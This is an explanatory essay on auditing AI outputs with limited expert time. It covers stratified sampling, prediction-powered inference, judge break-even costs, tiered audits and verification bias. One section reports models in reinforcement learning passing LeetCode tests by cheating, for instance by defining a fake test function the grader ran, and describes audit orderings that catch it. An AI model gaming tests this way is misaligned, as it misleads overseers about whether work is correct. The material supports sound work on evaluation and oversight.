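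Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. A verifier that rejected every paper with a real error would have rejected 11 good results, so the validator has to separate minor errors from substantial ones.

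The review-load formula counts every review equally, but some take much longer than others. In Feng and colleagues' study of the Erdős problems, experts graded about 15 answers for each one that correctly addressed the intended question. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers and left 63, or about five per useful result. But those 63 needed the slowest work, because Feng and colleagues spent longer checking whether an answer addressed the intended question and whether a solution already existed than they did checking correctness.

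### Estimating the error rate with fewer expert labels

An audit that estimates an error rate can also use fewer labels, as long as it randomly selects the outputs that experts read. One way is to group outputs by the model's stated confidence and sample randomly from every group. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which it was right 80.5% of the time. With 200 labels divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the estimate's typical error was 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points.

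Giving every group the same number of labels raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because small groups got labels that would have been more useful in large ones. With this equal split, 200 labels were about as informative as 73 random ones. The method can work even if the confidence figures are inaccurate, because it uses them only to sort the outputs into groups. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, one model's average confidence was almost 60 points higher than its accuracy.

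A second way is to have a model grade every output and experts grade a random few, as in prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share that should go to experts. For pass-or-fail grades, their formula becomes

share = √[(m/e) × d / (π(1 − π) − d)],

where m and e are the costs of a model grade and an expert grade, d is how often the two disagree, and π is the share of outputs that the experts would reject. If d is nearly as large as π(1 − π), or larger, the model is not worth using and experts should grade everything in the sample.

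The table applies the formula to a case where experts would reject 30% of outputs and an expert grade costs 1,000 times as much as a model grade.

| Model and expert disagree on | Share to send to experts | Cost of the same precision, compared with experts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 51% |
| 15% | 5.0% | 74% |
| 21% or more | 100% | 100% |

These savings require a long list of outputs. With 10% disagreement, matching the precision of 200 expert grades takes about 98 expert grades plus nearly 3,300 model grades. A search that produced 300 selected outputs could not reduce expert grading that much.

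Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to target experts' time without biasing the estimate. The chance of sending an output to an expert should be proportional to the square root of the chance that the model and the expert disagree on it, up to a maximum of 100%. An output with a 36% chance of disagreement is then twice as likely to go to an expert as one with a 9% chance. Auditors then weight each expert grade by the inverse of its chance of selection, and every output must have some chance of selection. They have to estimate the disagreement rates, for example from a pilot sample.

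If auditors instead use the Rogan–Gladen correction, human labels go into measuring the judge's error rates. Choi and colleagues calculated how expensive a human label must be before this costs less than having people grade a random sample. In the notation used earlier, with sensitivity s, specificity t and rejection rate q, the break-even cost is

m × D / [√(π(1 − π)) − √A]²,

where

D = q(1 − q) / (s + t − 1)²

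and

A = [π√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − π)√(t(1 − t))]² / (s + t − 1)².

D reflects the uncertainty in the judge's rejection rate, and A reflects the uncertainty in its measured error rates. If A is at least π(1 − π), using the judge never saves money, however expensive human labels are.

Whether using a judge saves money depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose 30% of outputs are wrong. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity saves money once a human label costs about 6 times as much as a model grade. At 88%, the human label must cost about 420 times as much. Below the earlier threshold of about 87%, using the judge never saves money.

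On MMLU-Pro, only six pairings could save labels, and their break-even costs at October 2026 prices were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 per human label. On MMMU-Pro, none of the 56 pairings had a break-even cost. Grading a research proof surely costs more than $21.55, so the main obstacle there is accuracy rather than price.

The audit that needed the fewest human labels used GPT-5.5 to judge Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Judges are less useful for auditing leading models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as grading the answers directly. These calculations leave out the effort of finding enough known-wrong outputs to test the judge on.

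### Why random audits remove few errors

A random audit can measure an error rate well but do little to lower it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* tested this in a simulation with no language models. A simple classifier picked one of ten answers, a verifier checked it, and the rejected items became training data for the next round. On 70% of inputs, the verifier accepted any answer the classifier gave.

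After eight rounds, the error rate among delivered answers had levelled off at 0.25. Auditing a random 40% of items lowered it only to 0.22. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots, and rejecting any answer that at least one of them flagged, lowered it to 0.14 but required four checks per answer.

The paper's explanation, that most random audits fell on items the verifier could already judge, is hard to reconcile with a blind region covering 70% of inputs. A more likely reason is that the audits only supplied training data and did not correct the delivered answers. Correcting 40% of those answers would have reduced the error to about 0.15. The extra verifiers, by contrast, stopped wrong answers before delivery. Their advantage would be smaller with real models, which often share blind spots. The paper cautions that the sizes of these effects are specific to the simulation.

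### Auditing problems with few accepted answers first

Experts or expensive checks can remove more errors by starting with the problems on which a cheap test accepted the fewest answers. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, a cheap test scored them, and training reinforced the answers that scored above their group's average. Some answers passed by cheating, for example by defining a fake test function that the grader then ran. A stronger check could catch these answers, but the budget covered only about a third of the answers that passed.

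Li and colleagues sorted the groups by the number of passing answers and checked whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest. The order matters because training compares each answer with the others in its group. In a group of 16, a lone passing answer gets a push of 3.75 units, while each of 12 passing answers gets 0.56, so catching a cheat prevents much more harm when it is the only passing answer. A caught cheat received a score as far below an ordinary failure as a pass was above it.

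Training on LeetCode programming problems started from a model that cheated in 24% of its answers. The table shows the results of three runs per method, except for training without audits, which was run once.

| Audit | Cheating in the last ten training steps | Strong-check labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero | About half as many as random order |
| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% | Baseline |
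| None | 53% | None |

The targeted audit used fewer labels because its budget was a share of the passing answers, and fewer answers passed once cheating stopped. In a second environment, Countdown-Code, it used 28% as many labels as a full audit, and the model's accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of its accuracy under the full audit.

The method failed to stop the cheating when the budget covered only 10% of passing answers. It also did no better than random selection when a caught cheat received only the ordinary failing score. Li and colleagues assume that the stronger check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the model. They warn that training would push the model towards any blind spot in that check. In both environments the check was an inexpensive program, so they have not tested the method with expensive or fallible graders such as human experts.

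Applying this rule to selected outputs is an inference, because Li and colleagues studied training, not search. The earlier example with easy and hard problems gives a separate reason to expect it to work, since most of the wrong accepted answers came from the hard problems, where few candidates passed. An expert who wants to remove errors should therefore start with the hard problems.

The rule would miss errors that most candidates share, such as a common misreading of the problem, because such errors produce a high pass rate. Similarly, as cheating spread in Li and colleagues' runs with the lighter penalty, the share of cheats in groups with at least 12 passing answers out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%, and the low-pass groups no longer held more cheats than random groups.

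### Reading only part of each output

Experts may be tempted to save time by checking only parts of a long output. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much confidence such a spot check justifies. If an output has n claims, f of them false, the chance that a random check of b claims finds no error is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n.

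Suppose half of all outputs are fully correct and the other half contain two false claims each. If an output has 10 claims, and five are checked and found true, the chance that it is fully correct rises from 50% to 82%. If it has 80 claims, the same check raises the chance only to 53%. Reaching 80% requires checking 40 of the 80 claims, and reaching 90% requires checking 53.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the formula on sets of claims with known labels, assuming that the checker makes no mistakes and picks claims at random. An expert reading a proof can probably do better than random selection by checking the hardest step first, since model-written proofs are often rushed there.

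Partial reading also makes the error rate harder to estimate. An expert who reads a random 40 of a proof's 80 steps catches 75% of proofs with two errors, but only 50% of those with one. The share of wrong proofs the expert catches therefore depends on how many errors they contain, which nobody knows beforehand.

### Combining model and expert grades in a tiered audit

In a tiered audit, a model grades every selected output, then experts grade everything the model rejected and a random share of what it passed. The experts remove the rejected outputs that are wrong, restore those that are good, and use the random share to estimate how many errors the model missed.

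Suppose a search selects 2,000 outputs and 500 of them are wrong. The grader model rejects 300 of the wrong outputs and 150 of the correct ones, so it rejects 450 in total and passes 1,550, of which 200 are wrong. The table compares four ways to use expert time, assuming the experts make no mistakes.

| What experts read | Expert readings | Wrong outputs found | Estimated false discovery rate | 95% margin |
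|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 600 of all outputs | 600 | About 150 | 25% | ±2.9 points |
| All 450 rejections and a random 150 passes | 600 | About 319 | 25% | ±4.0 points |
| A random 174 rejections and a random 426 passes | 600 | About 171 | 25% | ±2.4 points |
| All 450 rejections and no passes | 450 | 300 | 15% | Unknown |

The second design finds more than twice as many errors as simple random reading, but its estimate has a wider margin of error. The third gives the most precise estimate for 600 readings because it uses most of them on the large group of passed outputs, but it finds few errors. A developer about to release the outputs would prefer the second design, and one comparing two verifiers would prefer the third.

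Dropping the random share saves 150 readings but leaves no estimate of how many errors the model missed. The experts confirm 300 errors among the 2,000 outputs and report an error rate of 15%, although the true rate is 25%. After they remove those errors, 200 of the remaining 1,700 outputs (12%) are still wrong, and no expert has read any of the 200. The model would also appear to have caught every error, although it caught only 60% of them.

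Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test are more likely to receive the definitive examination than those with a negative one. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out the unexamined patients makes the test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lungs in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive examination.

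Examining a random sample of the patients who tested negative avoids verification bias, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns that the sample must be large enough to include a reasonable number of missed cases, because statistical corrections work poorly when there are few. In an audit, if 2% of the outputs that a model passes are wrong, a random sample of 50 of them will contain no errors 36% of the time, compared with 5% for a sample of 150.

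*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) gives an example from Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans. Model judges scored all the benchmark results, and people then checked a random 20%, or 272 items. They agreed with the judges on 261. On the other 11, the verdicts differed by one step of severity, but none changed a claim from supported to unsupported or the reverse. Even with no such reversals in the sample, the true rate could still be about 1%. The people also saw the judge's verdict on each item, so they may have agreed too readily.

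Unless auditors check a random sample of the outputs that passed, a system can get much worse while its own figures stay the same. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* also reports an experiment with real models, in which GPT-4o-mini checked a smaller model's answers to school mathematics problems. The system repeatedly retrained the smaller model on corrected versions of the answers that GPT-4o-mini rejected. Throughout the experiment, GPT-4o-mini estimated that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the answer key showed that the true share ranged from 14% to 32%.
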